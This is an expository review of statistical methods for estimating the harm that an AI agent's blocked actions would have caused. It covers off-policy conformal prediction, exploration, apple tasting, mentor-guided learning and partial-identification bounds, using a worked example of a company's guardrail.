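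They also changed the score so that a prediction set can consist of separate pieces, which helps when an outcome tends to be very low or very high. With 9,000 cases, their sets averaged 8.22 in length, against 10.30 for the standard method, and both covered about 90% of outcomes. Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Inference of Individual Treatment Effects Using Conditional Density Estimates*, likewise score each outcome by its estimated probability density, and argue that earlier intervals for treatment effects were wider than necessary. Shorter sets are useful when harm is a quantity, such as the cost of an outage, but they don't solve the problem of actions that were rarely or never taken. Ge and colleagues leave weak overlap between treatment groups to future work, and in a test based on data from a study of students they kept all propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

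### Comparing whole decision rules

A company that is considering a new guardrail wants to know what would happen under the new rule as a whole. Predictions of this kind are off-policy, because they concern one decision rule and use data collected under another. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, extend weighted conformal prediction to rules that choose among several actions at random. (A contextual bandit is a problem in which each case calls for a single decision.) Cases arrive with the same features under both rules, but the outcomes that follow have different probabilities. The weight is therefore

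w(x, y) = P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x).

This weight depends on the outcome y, so the analyst has to test each possible outcome of a new case separately. Calculating the weight also requires a model of how likely each outcome is after each action. Such a model could predict the new rule's outcomes directly, without conformal prediction, but Taufiq and colleagues expected the weighted method to be less sensitive to the model's errors.

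Their first experiment supports this. It simulated a problem with four actions, used 5,000 calibration cases and aimed for 90% coverage. For the new rule that differed most from the old one, the weighted method covered 91% of outcomes, and using the model directly covered 87%. Ordinary conformal prediction, which ignores the change of rule, covered 85%. Another method, which reweights outcomes but gives every case the same interval, covered 94%, but its intervals were more than four times as long as the weighted method's.

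The second experiment used Microsoft data on how relevant websites were to users. The old rule chose among five sites, showing the one with the highest predicted relevance half the time and each of the others an eighth of the time. The new rules showed the top site less often, as little as 10% of the time. Coverage with reweighting stayed between 89% and 91%, while ordinary conformal prediction became too cautious, with coverage reaching 96%. No site was more than 1.8 times as likely to appear under a new rule as under the old one, so the reweighting was mild. Taufiq and colleagues warn that results may suffer when the two rules overlap less.

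The coverage is an average, as in ordinary conformal prediction. If a looser guardrail changes the decision on 1% of proposals, overall coverage can be 90% even if every prediction set for that 1% is wrong. Taufiq and colleagues also offer a class-conditional version, which again requires logged examples of each outcome.

In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022) avoid needing an outcome model by selecting logged cases so that the selection looks as if the new rule had produced it. For each logged case, they draw a pretend action at random and keep the case only if the pretend action matches the real one.

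Zhang and colleagues draw each pretend action in proportion to its probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose that, for a certain kind of proposal, the old rule executes 80% and blocks 20%, while the new rule would execute half. The pretend action is then "execute" 20% of the time and "block" 80% of the time. Executed proposals with a matching draw make up 16% of the total, and blocked proposals with a matching draw make up another 16%, so the selected cases are split evenly, as under the new rule. Drawing the pretend actions from the new rule itself doesn't generally work. In this example, the matches would be 40% executed and 10% blocked, so the selected cases would still be 80% executed.

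The selection changes the mix of features, and a further weight corrects for this. That weight depends only on the two rules, so if the analyst knows the old rule, coverage is exact even if the outcome model is poor. Zhang and colleagues used the method to predict how often each user would search in an experiment with about two million daily users of a short-video app, some of whom saw a pop-up recommending the search function. The target was to cover 90% of outcomes, and four versions of the method covered between 89.6% and 91.0%. This is good evidence that the method works on real data with known propensities.

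### Sequences of actions

An AI agent usually takes many actions in a row, and the weights for sequences can become enormous. The probability of a particular sequence is a product of two kinds of factor: how likely the rule was to choose each action, and how likely the world was to respond as it did. The world responds in the same way under both rules, so those factors cancel. What remains is a product of one ratio per step:

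[π_new(a₁ | x₁) / π_old(a₁ | x₁)] × … × [π_new(a_H | x_H) / π_old(a_H | x_H)],

where π is the probability that a rule chooses action a in situation x, and H is the number of steps. If every ratio is 2, the product after 20 steps is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. One such sequence can outweigh a million ordinary ones, and many other sequences have weights close to zero. The estimate then depends on a handful of cases, however long the log is.

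Zhang and colleagues' version for sequences requires the pretend action to match the real one at every step. With the 32% match rate from the example above, only about 7 of 2,000 five-step sequences would remain. To reduce this loss, they either keep every sequence and weight it by its chance of selection, or repeat the random selection many times and combine the results. In simulations with 2,000 sequences of up to five steps, coverage was generally close to the target. They write that the method would be inefficient for long sequences and that they do not know how to avoid this.

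Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, applied reweighting to longer sequences of decisions. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. They predict a sequence's total reward from its starting point. To get each weight, they average the product of ratios over logged sequences with the same starting point and total reward, which smooths out some of the extreme values. They considered training a neural network to predict the weights, but found this difficult for long sequences because most of the products are close to zero and a few are huge, so the network tends to output zero.

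Foffano and colleagues also calibrate the two ends of the interval separately, so the whole interval can move. Earlier methods centred it on the old rule's typical result and widened it until it covered the new rule's results.

The test used a simulated shop that decides each day how much stock to order, over 20 or 40 days. The old rule followed a good ordering plan but chose at random 40% of the time, while the new rules chose at random between 15% and 65% of the time. Over 20 days, intervals with a fixed centre kept 90% coverage by growing wider, while intervals with a movable centre had good coverage and were shorter. Over 40 days, the conformal methods did better than a comparison method without a coverage guarantee, which kept 90% coverage only when the old and new rules were almost the same.

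Even in this small problem, the possible weights were very large. For the new rule with the most random choices, the ratio at a single step could reach 0.65/0.4, or 1.625, so the product could reach about 16,000 over 20 days and about 270 million over 40 days. Foffano and colleagues' worst-case formula requires more than ten billion logged sequences for every combination of starting stock and total reward to guarantee that each weight is estimated to within 0.1 at 20 days. The simulation gave useful intervals with far less data, but the guarantee for those intervals depends on the accuracy of the weights.

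The ratio is one wherever the two rules agree, so the total number of steps matters less than the number at which they differ. If a new guardrail treats 18 of 20 steps as the old one did, and is twice as likely to allow the actions taken at the other two, the product of the ratios is only 4. Reweighting therefore suits a small change to a guardrail much better than a new agent, which may change the probability of every action.

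### Decisions that depend on the prediction sets

Prediction sets that are reliable for each action separately can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, and the prediction set for each one is right in 90% of cases. Suppose no two sets are wrong in the same case, and each wrong set omits a harm that the action would cause. In each case, exactly one action then wrongly appears safe. If the other nine sets all include harm, a cautious agent will choose the action that appears safe and cause harm every time.

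Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, address this problem. They require coverage for the action that the agent chooses after looking at the sets:

P(Y(π(X)) ∈ C(X, π(X))) ≥ 1−α,

where C(X, a) is the prediction set for action a and π(X) is the chosen action. They call this policy-coupled coverage. The agent finds the worst outcome in each action's set and chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. Zheng and Jin prove that if this coverage is all that the agent knows about the world, no other way of choosing has a better worst case.

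The requirement is circular, because the agent uses the sets to choose an action, and that choice determines which sets have to be right. Zheng and Jin avoid this by dividing the log into three parts. They fit a model of outcomes on the first part, fix the decision rule using the second, and calibrate the sets on the third in a way that leaves the agent's choices unchanged. For the calibration, they use only logged cases in which the recorded action matches the one the new rule would choose, and they weight each case by one over its propensity.

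Zheng and Jin tested their method on data from an experiment in which a retailer had randomly sent marketing emails to some of 64,000 customers. The decision was whether to email a customer, and the outcome was whether the customer visited the website. Emailing was worth 0.90 if the customer visited and 0.10 if not. Not emailing was worth 0.25 if the customer visited and 0.40 if not. They compared their method with one that builds a single prediction set per customer and ignores the effect of the email on the outcome. Both methods reached the target coverage at every level from 80% to 98%, but the new one guaranteed a higher average value. It could more often rule out a visit from a customer it did not email at the higher coverage levels, and it assigned emails to more customers at the lower ones.

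In a simulation with three actions, the new method met its target, but the single-set method fell slightly short because the agent's choices changed the outcomes the set was supposed to predict.

Every customer in the email experiment had at least a one-in-three chance of getting each treatment, so the log contained matching cases for any choice the new rule might make. A log from a guardrail with a fixed threshold would contain no matching cases for a new rule that allowed the actions the guardrail blocked.

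## Taking some actions at random so that their outcomes are seen

A company can observe some of the missing outcomes by occasionally executing actions that its guardrail would reject. For example, it might let through a random 1% of the proposals above the threshold and record what happens. Statisticians call this exploration. A decision rule's exploration floor, written π_min, is the smallest probability with which it takes any action. A floor above zero restores positivity, so the company can reweight its log. It also gets new harm labels from observed outcomes, but some of the released actions may do harm.

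### The feedback loop

Companies often recalibrate a model as new outcomes arrive. The model's predictions affect which actions the company takes, and those actions determine which outcomes are available for the next calibration. An overestimate of danger can therefore persist, because the company may avoid the actions whose outcomes would correct it.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a simple but extreme lending example. (Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they predict, as when applicants adjust their finances to qualify for a loan.) Every applicant would repay. A single feature x is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the rest. The model has one adjustable number θ, between 0 and a maximum B, and estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts anyone whose estimate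 is at least 50%.

With labels for everyone, the best fit for this crude model is θ = 0, which gives every applicant a 50% chance of repaying. But if θ starts above zero, the lender accepts only the applicants with x = +1 and sees them all repay. Retraining on those labels then raises θ to B. If B is 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying. Nobody in this example reacts to the model, so selective labels alone cause the error.

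Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about rejected applicants, within limits set by how quickly repayment can change with the features. In a simulation of 400 rounds of lending, a lender using this method performed nearly as well as one with every label. A standard doubly robust estimator diverged, possibly because a fixed threshold violates its assumptions. When a fixed threshold decides who is accepted, the lender cannot use accepted applicants alone to learn how quickly repayment changes. In one test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this rate from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

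### Three kinds of coverage

Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, analyse the same loop for conformal prediction. In each round, a situation arises and the method gives a prediction set for every available action. The decision rule then picks one action at random, with known probabilities that may depend on the situation and on everything logged so far. Only that action's outcome enters the log. They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

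- Marginal coverage is the share of all rounds in which the set for the action taken contained its outcome.
- Action-conditional coverage is the same share, counted only over the rounds in which the rule took a particular action.
- Counterfactual coverage is the share of all rounds in which a particular action's set contained the outcome that the action would have had, whether or not the rule took it.

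The first two are visible directly in the log. Comparing an action with its alternatives requires counterfactual coverage, which depends on potential outcomes that nobody saw.

Adaptive conformal inference, a standard method for data that arrive over time, controls marginal coverage. It keeps a running error allowance αₜ and updates it after each round:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if not. A miss lowers the allowance, which makes later sets wider. Qiao and colleagues confirm that marginal coverage approaches its target even when predictions influence actions. This is a weak guarantee, since a method could reach 90% by giving a set with every outcome in nine rounds out of ten and an empty set in the tenth.

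Their impossibility theorem shows that counterfactual coverage can stay wrong no matter how long the log is. The proof uses two equally common situations, one calm and one volatile, and an action whose outcomes vary more in the volatile one. The rule takes this action three-quarters of the time in the calm situation and a quarter of the time in the volatile one. If the outcomes are spread twice as widely in the volatile situation, a cut-off that covers 90% of the action's logged outcomes covers about 96% of the calm ones and 71% of the volatile ones. Since the two situations are equally common, counterfactual coverage is only about 84%, and a longer log doesn't correct this because it just gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong cut-off.

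The theorem puts the expected gap for the worst-covered action at no less than

c × ρ − L × ε.

Here ρ measures how much the choice of action can change the distribution of outcomes in a given situation, ε is the method's average error in tracking the logged cut-off, and c and L are constants. More data shrinks ε but not ρ.

The theorem doesn't cover every choice of score. Its example no longer works if the analyst divides each score by the correct spread for its situation and action. In one simulation, this cut the standard method's worst gap from 28 percentage points to less than one. But the analyst has to know the spread or learn it from past outcomes, and a rule that never takes the action in some situations produces no outcomes to learn from there.

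### Weighting the errors

Qiao and colleagues' remedy keeps a separate error allowance for each action and replaces errₜ with a weighted error:

Zₜ(a) = (1 / πₜ(a)) × errₜ if the rule took action a, and 0 otherwise,

where πₜ(a) is the action's propensity in that round. This is the same inverse weighting that batch methods apply to a fixed log, but here it drives a correction after every round. If the rule takes an action 5% of the time, for example, each logged miss counts as 20.

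The weighted error is noisy when propensities are small, and it is wrong when the propensities are wrong. A doubly robust version therefore starts from a model's estimate m of the miss probability and uses the log to correct it:

Z = m + (1 / p) × (errₜ − m) if the rule took the action, and Z = m otherwise,

where p is the estimated propensity. Its average error is the product of the two estimates' errors, divided by p. If m is 15% when the truth is 10%, and p is 6% when the truth is 5%, the result is off by 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.06, or 0.8 percentage points. The simpler weighting would be off by 1.7 points.

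With known propensities, the coverage error of either version after T rounds is of order

(T × π_min)^(−1/2),

apart from a logarithmic factor. T × π_min is the number of outcomes that the rule can count on seeing for its rarest action. With 100 of them the error is of the order of ten percentage points, and getting it down to one point takes about 10,000. Qiao and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor, unless it resorts to uninformative sets much of the time.

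### What exploration achieved, and what it cost

Most of the tests simulated 20,000 rounds with a 90% coverage target. With two actions, the standard methods' worst counterfactual coverage missed the target by 25 to 37 percentage points, and that of both weighted versions by less than two. With 20 actions and a floor of 0.5%, adaptive conformal inference missed by 42 points and the weighted versions by about seven. When the floor was 0.1%, the nominal 90% sets from adaptive conformal inference covered about 42% of one action's counterfactual outcomes.

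These failures came more from how actions were chosen than from how rarely they were taken. In a test with five actions, adaptive conformal inference had marginal coverage of exactly 90%, but its counterfactual coverage was off by 19 points for an action that the rule took half the time. It was off by less than one point for two actions that the rule took only 5% of the time. The rule took the rare actions purely at random, so their logged outcomes were representative, but it favoured the common action in particular situations, which skewed that action's logged outcomes. A company should therefore choose at random which blocked actions to release, instead of letting staff pick the ones that look safe.

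Weighting made little difference on tasks built from a fashion website's recommendation logs and from share prices, where the standard method was off by only about 2.5 points. Inaccurate propensities could also undo the benefit of weighting. In a simulation where the analyst wrongly assumed that every action was equally likely, the simple weighted version was off by 25 points, no better than the standard method. The doubly robust version was off by only three points in that simulation, but by 31 in another test where both the propensities and the outcome model were crude.

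A separate experiment with ten actions measured how much exploring worsened results. The measure was excess loss, which is how much worse the rule's choices were, on average, than the best action in each situation.

| Exploration floor per action | Coverage error (doubly robust) | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23 points | 0.040 |
| 1% | 10 points | 0.199 |
| 5% | 2 points | 0.910 |

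A 5% floor on each of ten actions commits half of the probability in advance, so the high loss is unsurprising. A simpler method that reweights the 500 most recent outcomes for each action did better at the two lower floors, with errors of 15 and 5 points, but it needs the same exploration. Qiao and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, keeping the coverage error below δ requires a total excess loss proportional to 1/δ, so halving the allowed error doubles the minimum loss.

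Adding up losses in this way makes sense for irrelevant recommendations or poor trades, where one bad choice is tolerable. Qiao and colleagues also restrict their method to outcomes one step ahead, so it does not cover actions that change every later situation, as irreversible harms do.

### Apple tasting

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion about exploration much earlier. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies a learner that must accept or reject each item in a series and finds out whether an item was good only if it accepts it. In the usual example, the items are apples, and tasting a rotten one and discarding a good one both count as mistakes.

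Suppose a learner that always sees the answer would wrongly taste at most M₊ apples and wrongly discard at most M₋. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the result, a randomised learner that sees only what it tastes can keep its expected mistakes over T apples to

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

The square root comes from a trade-off between tasting rotten apples and discarding good ones. If the learner tastes each apple it would have discarded with probability p, it tastes up to pT rotten ones. For each error about good apples, it discards about 1/p good apples before it tastes one and discovers the error, so it discards about M₋/p good apples in total. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋). With 10,000 apples and M₋ = 1, the learner should taste 1% of its rejects and expect up to 200 mistakes. As T grows, the number of mistakes keeps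 rising, but their share of all decisions falls.

Raman and colleagues show that, when some rule in a known class fits every label, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays constant or grows like √T or T. If every kind of apple is good except one, the learner can taste everything until it meets the rotten kind, and it makes only one mistake. If every kind is rotten except one, mistakes grow like √T, because a learner that never tastes a suspect apple never finds the good kind. For a guardrail, the first case means allowing every action until one causes harm. That harmful action counts as one mistake whether it deletes a spare file or all the customer records.

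A learner can also explore without randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives such a learner, whose mistakes over n cases grow only slightly faster than √n. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) find that letting the learner choose the order of the cases can reduce the number of mistakes to logarithmic growth for some problems, but that others still require roughly √n mistakes, or a number proportional to n.

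### Paying forecasters for honest predictions

Exploration is also needed when a decision-maker pays experts to forecast what each action would do. The decision-maker can score only the forecast for the chosen action, and an expert can exploit this. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, depending on which one a market of forecasters rates as more likely to make a profit. The market's current estimates are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

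If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the report did not improve the wind forecast. If the expert instead corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under a standard scoring rule.

Chen and colleagues prove that a market can make honest reporting the best strategy for every forecast, whichever action the company ends up favouring, only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagree only about an action that the company will never take expect the same payment for any report, so no payment scheme can make both prefer the truth. When every action has some chance, dividing the usual score by the chance of the chosen action makes honesty the best strategy. Chen and colleagues compare this to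 a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If every question might be marked, and the marks for less likely questions count for proportionately more, students have no reason to neglect any question.

The chance of taking an action can be tiny, but if that action is drawn, the company has to take it even when the forecasts predict disaster. The payments also grow as the chance shrinks, so the score for an action with a one-in-1,000 chance is multiplied by 1,000. Chen and colleagues suggest an alternative: asking a single expert which action to take and rewarding the expert for good results. This requires no randomness, but it does not ensure honest forecasts for the other actions.

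### Releasing 1% of the blocked actions

In the running example, the guardrail blocked 300 of 10,000 proposals. Releasing each one with a probability of 1% would produce about three outcomes, with a 5% chance of none. Each outcome stands for 100 proposals, so the estimated number of harms among the 300 can only be 0, 100, 200 and so on.

If three released actions all turn out harmless, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is still 63%, or about 190 of the 300, so the company has learned very little. If one of the three destroys the customer records, the company learns something about the danger but suffers the harm the guardrail was there to prevent.

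Collecting outcomes for longer also increases the total risk. Suppose ten of every 300 blocked actions would cause a catastrophe. After ten batches of 10,000 proposals, the company would have about 30 outcomes, and the chance that at least one was a catastrophe would be 63%. Even if all 30 were harmless, the upper limit on the estimated catastrophe rate would still be about 10%, three times the true rate. Exploration can therefore measure minor harms that the company can tolerate repeatedly, but it is a poor way to measure catastrophes.

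A guarantee of counterfactual coverage would not be enough either, because it averages over all 10,000 proposals and only 3% of them were blocked. The company could calibrate on the blocked proposals alone, but T × π_min would then be 300 × 0.01 = 3, which is far too small for a useful guarantee.

### Limiting exploration to what can be undone

One option is to explore only reversible actions. Suppose 240 of the 300 blocked actions affect only files with backups. The company could release a random 5% of them and see about 12 outcomes, though it would have to restore some files. The other 60, which probably include most of the potential catastrophes, would keep a propensity of zero, so the company would observe none of their outcomes.

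The company also has to predict which actions are reversible before anyone has taken them. A backup may be out of date, or the command may delete it too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe earlier work that tries to learn reversibility from the order of events. If one state always comes before another in the records, there is probably no way back from the second to the first. They note that this method has no formal performance guarantee.

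Another reply is to execute blocked actions in isolation, for instance on a copy of the company's systems. This can work well for a command whose effects stay inside the copy. It is less informative about an email to a customer or a payment to a supplier, because the harm depends on how people outside respond. Plaut and colleagues object similarly to training an agent entirely in a laboratory, because a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that the laboratory did not include.

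### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues' own proposal is to replace trial and error with questions. They argue that an agent that can learn only by trying things is in a hopeless position, because any untried action might be disastrous. In their model, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never observes how dangerous its actions were. Its objective is the probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, which is a product:

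μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

where μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t. The product is far more demanding than an average, because small risks compound over many steps.

The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent reuses the mentor's action from one situation in a similar one, it will be nearly as safe as the right action there. The loss of safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. They prove that even under this assumption, an agent must in general either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

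The result is better if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. The difference between the agent's total risk of catastrophe and the mentor's then approaches zero as T grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions permanently change what comes next and nobody can reset the agent. It shows that the agent's shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

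Learning from a mentor is the most promising of the replies for an agent that must avoid irreversible harm, but it does not supply the missing labels. The mentor demonstrates an action, which doesn't show what the alternatives would have done. If the company sent its 300 blocked proposals to an experienced engineer, it would get 300 judgements, but new values of Y(execute) only for the actions the engineer approved, which may be a biased sample. The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so if the engineer underestimates a danger, the agent can end up just as exposed to it, with no estimate of its size.

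## The view that missing outcomes allow only bounds

A company can report the lowest and highest harm rates that fit its log without executing its 300 blocked actions or making assumptions about them. Economists call this approach partial identification. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the distribution of the observed data is compatible with more than one value of it. The economist Charles Manski pioneered the approach in 1989. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), researchers had traditionally assumed that they could learn nothing useful about a quantity unless the data determined its exact value.

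### Worst-case bounds

The log gives every part of the overall harm rate except the rate among blocked actions, which must lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

P(harm | executed) × P(executed) ≤ P(Y(execute) = 1) ≤ P(harm | executed) × P(executed) + P(blocked).

If all 300 blocked actions were harmless, executing everything would have caused only the 12 minor harms in the log, a rate of 0.12%. If all of them were harmful, it would have caused 312 harms, or 3.12%. The log alone cannot rule out any rate in between.

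The width of this range equals the share of actions blocked, however long the log is. Sampling error is separate and much smaller here. For catastrophes, the worst-case range is 0% to 3%, and applying the rule of three to the executed actions raises the upper end by only 0.03 percentage points.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, extend such bounds to measures of a model's performance, including calibration. Suppose the guardrail gave the 300 blocked actions an average harm probability of 20%. The true frequency of harm could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the guardrail may have overestimated it by up to 20 points or underestimated it by up to 80.

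### The sensitivity limit Γ

Worst-case bounds allow for the possibility that every blocked action was harmful, which few people would believe. Analysts can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the seen and unseen cases differ. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a limit on odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p). The sensitivity limit Γ caps how far the odds of harm in unseen cases can differ, in either direction, from the odds in comparable seen cases. If p is the probability of harm in the seen cases, the highest probability allowed in the unseen ones is

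Γp / (1 − p + Γp),

and the lowest is p / (p + Γ(1−p)). With p = 50% and Γ = 2, for example, the hidden probability lies between 33% and 67%. Setting Γ = 1 gives ignorability, which makes the two probabilities equal. As Γ grows, the range approaches the worst-case bounds.

For the company, p is 12/9,700, or about 0.12%. The lower bound on the overall rate stays near 0.12% whatever the limit, but the upper bound depends heavily on it:

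| Γ | Highest harm rate among blocked actions | Harms among the 300 | Upper bound over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.4 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 4 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 11% | 33 | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 166 | 1.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 300 | 3.12% |

The table makes the favorable assumption that all 10,000 proposals are comparable. Γ is meant to compare seen and unseen cases with the same recorded features, but when a guardrail uses a fixed threshold, no executed action is rated as highly as a blocked one. Γ therefore has to cover every difference between the two groups, including those the guardrail was designed to detect.

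The formula also fails for harms that nobody has seen. If p is zero, the highest hidden probability is also zero, however large Γ is. Mansouri warns that this restriction needs scrutiny when the apparent certainty comes from a fitted model. An analyst who entered the company's clean record on catastrophes would conclude that none of the 300 blocked actions could have caused one. If the analyst replaced zero with the rule-of-three limit of 0.031% and set Γ to 1,000, as many as 71 of the 300 could have been catastrophic.

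### Who can set the limit

The log cannot determine Γ, so someone has to choose it. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, trace this kind of reasoning to a 1959 study of smoking and lung cancer. The researchers asked how strong a hidden cause, such as a hormone, would have to be to account for the link. They concluded that it would have to be so strongly associated with smoking that no such factor could reasonably exist.

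That argument doesn't work for a guardrail, because its decisions to block actions are supposed to be strongly associated with harm, so assuming a small Γ means assuming that the guardrail barely works. If the blocked actions had an average rating of 20% and the ratings were accurate, their odds of harm would be about 200 times those of the executed actions. The company can't claim that its guardrail is accurate and also assume that Γ is 10. It also can't take 200 from the ratings, because it doesn't know whether they are accurate above the threshold.

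The company could ask an engineer instead. Mansouri gives a formula for converting a judgement about probabilities into a limit, Γ. If the seen rate is 10% and an expert thinks the hidden rate is between 5% and 20%, Γ is 2.25. If an engineer thought that up to 30% of the company's blocked actions would do minor harm, Γ would be about 350. Putting 350 back into the formula returns the engineer's 30%, so the bound is only as good as that judgement.

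Rambachan and colleagues prefer to place limits on outcomes. Many earlier methods instead limit how hidden information influenced past decisions. They argue that it is hard to reason about what judges, doctors or managers knew and how they used it. A loan may also depend on two decisions, the bank's offer and the applicant's acceptance. An automated guardrail's decision rule is known exactly, but knowing the rule does not reveal what the blocked actions would have done.

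Analysts can avoid choosing a value of Γ by calculating the point at which a conclusion fails, which Rambachan and colleagues call its breakdown level. Suppose the company wants to claim that executing everything would have caused minor harm in at most 0.5% of cases. That allows 38 harms among the blocked actions, so the claim holds up to a Γ of about 117. Readers can then decide whether a larger difference is plausible, as it is for a guardrail described as good at detecting danger.

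New evidence can also narrow the range. A random sample of the hidden cases would provide an estimate of Γ, but sampling blocked actions means releasing some at random, with the drawbacks already described. Mansouri notes that results from a sample chosen any other way apply only to the sampled cases unless they are adjusted.

Differences between decision-makers can also narrow the bounds. Suppose the company assigns flagged proposals at random to two human reviewers. The first blocks 10% of the proposals they receive, and another 14% get through and do harm. If the agent executed all of them, the harm rate would be between 14% and 24%. The second blocks 15%, and 5% get through and do harm, for a range of 5% to 20%. Both reviewers see the same mix of proposals, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, between 14% and 20%. Rambachan and colleagues build bounds of this kind into their method.

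In simulations, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) compared a learning method based on such ranges with one that added an assumption to get a single value. The range-based method was slightly more robust overall, and more accurate when the data violated that assumption. Both methods rely on comparing decision-makers, and a company with one fixed guardrail has no second one to compare.

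### Prediction sets when a hidden factor affected the decisions

The bounds so far concern rates over many cases, but Jin and colleagues apply the same idea to prediction sets for individual cases. The weighted conformal method of Lei and Candès weights each logged case based on its propensity. These weights are correct only under ignorability. If a human reviewer also relied on unrecorded information, the correct weights are unknown.

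Jin and colleagues assume that the unrecorded information changes the odds of a case being executed by at most a factor of Γ. This is a limit on decisions, not on harm, although the two nearly coincide when harm is rare and Γ is moderate. They prove that each weight then lies in a known range. For an action with propensity e, it is between

1 + (1/Γ) × (1−e)/e and 1 + Γ × (1−e)/e,

apart from a constant that cancels. At a propensity of 0.2, ignorability gives a weight of 5, while Γ = 2 allows anything from 3 to 9.

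The method then picks the cut-off under the least favourable weights. It tries each logged score as the cut-off, from lowest to highest, giving the smallest allowed weight to every score up to that point and the largest to every score above it. The new case's unknown score is treated as above the cut-off. The method chooses the first score at which the lower group's share of the total weight is at least 1−α. If the propensities are known and the limit is correct, coverage is at least 1−α.

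Allowing for violations of ignorability requires many more labels. Suppose 99 executed actions all had the same propensity, and the company wants 90% coverage for blocked actions of the same kind. Under ignorability, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. At Γ = 2 it is the 98th, and above about 3.3 the set has to include every outcome. An informative set requires at least 900 labelled actions at Γ = 10 and 90,000 at Γ = 100. Jin and colleagues show that a tighter cut-off is possible in principle, because one can see from the log how the features of executed and blocked actions differ, but they leave this to later work. No refinement helps with actions that the guardrail always blocks, because even their smallest allowed weight is infinite.

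They tested the method on simulated data in which a hidden factor of known strength, up to Γ = 5, influenced the decisions in nearly the worst possible way. The sets reached their target coverage at every sample size, while sets computed as if there were no hidden factor fell short.

They also applied it to data on a programme meant to change students' attitudes to learning. For each student, they calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the evidence that the programme had helped. Only 20% of students had a value above 1.05, so for most students even a very weak hidden factor could account for any apparent benefit. The value was above 2 for 7.2% of students.

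### The worst prediction errors

An average can hide a model's worst errors, and selective labels can hide them further. Mansouri therefore studies conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5% at a level of 95%. The loss is the model's prediction error, not the size of the harm, so a confident and wrong prediction about a deleted file counts as much as one about the loss of all customer records.

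Mansouri begins with two models, one that always predicts harm and one that never does. Outcomes are visible for a quarter of cases, and half of those were harmful, so each model is wrong in half of the visible cases. If no hidden case was harmful, the model that never predicts harm is wrong in 12.5% of all cases and the other in 87.5%. With a loss of 1 for each error, their average losses over the worst half of cases are 0.25 and 1. If every hidden case was harmful, both pairs of figures swap. The same records are therefore consistent with opposite rankings, even if the analyst has an unlimited number of them.

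This example puts no limit on the hidden outcomes. With a limit, Mansouri derives the exact range of tail losses that fit the data. For each hidden case, the method calculates the loss with and without harm. It finds the top of the range by giving whichever outcome has the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows, and the bottom by giving that outcome the lowest.

For example, suppose a model gives every case a 20% chance of harm, and the loss is the squared error, which is 0.64 if harm occurs and 0.04 if not. Half of the outcomes are visible, and a third of those are harmful. At Γ = 2, the harm rate among hidden cases is between 20% and 50%, so the average loss over the worst half of all cases is between 0.36 and 0.54.

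Mansouri proves that the range is sharp, meaning that each value in it results from some pattern of hidden outcomes within the limit. Narrowing it therefore requires more information or stronger assumptions. If the top of the range is below an acceptable loss, the model passes under every permitted pattern. If two models' ranges don't overlap, the model with the lower range has the lower loss.

In simulations, more data removed only part of the uncertainty. As the number of records rose from 1,000 to 100,000, the average width of the reported interval fell from 0.614 to 0.147. The part of that width caused by hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

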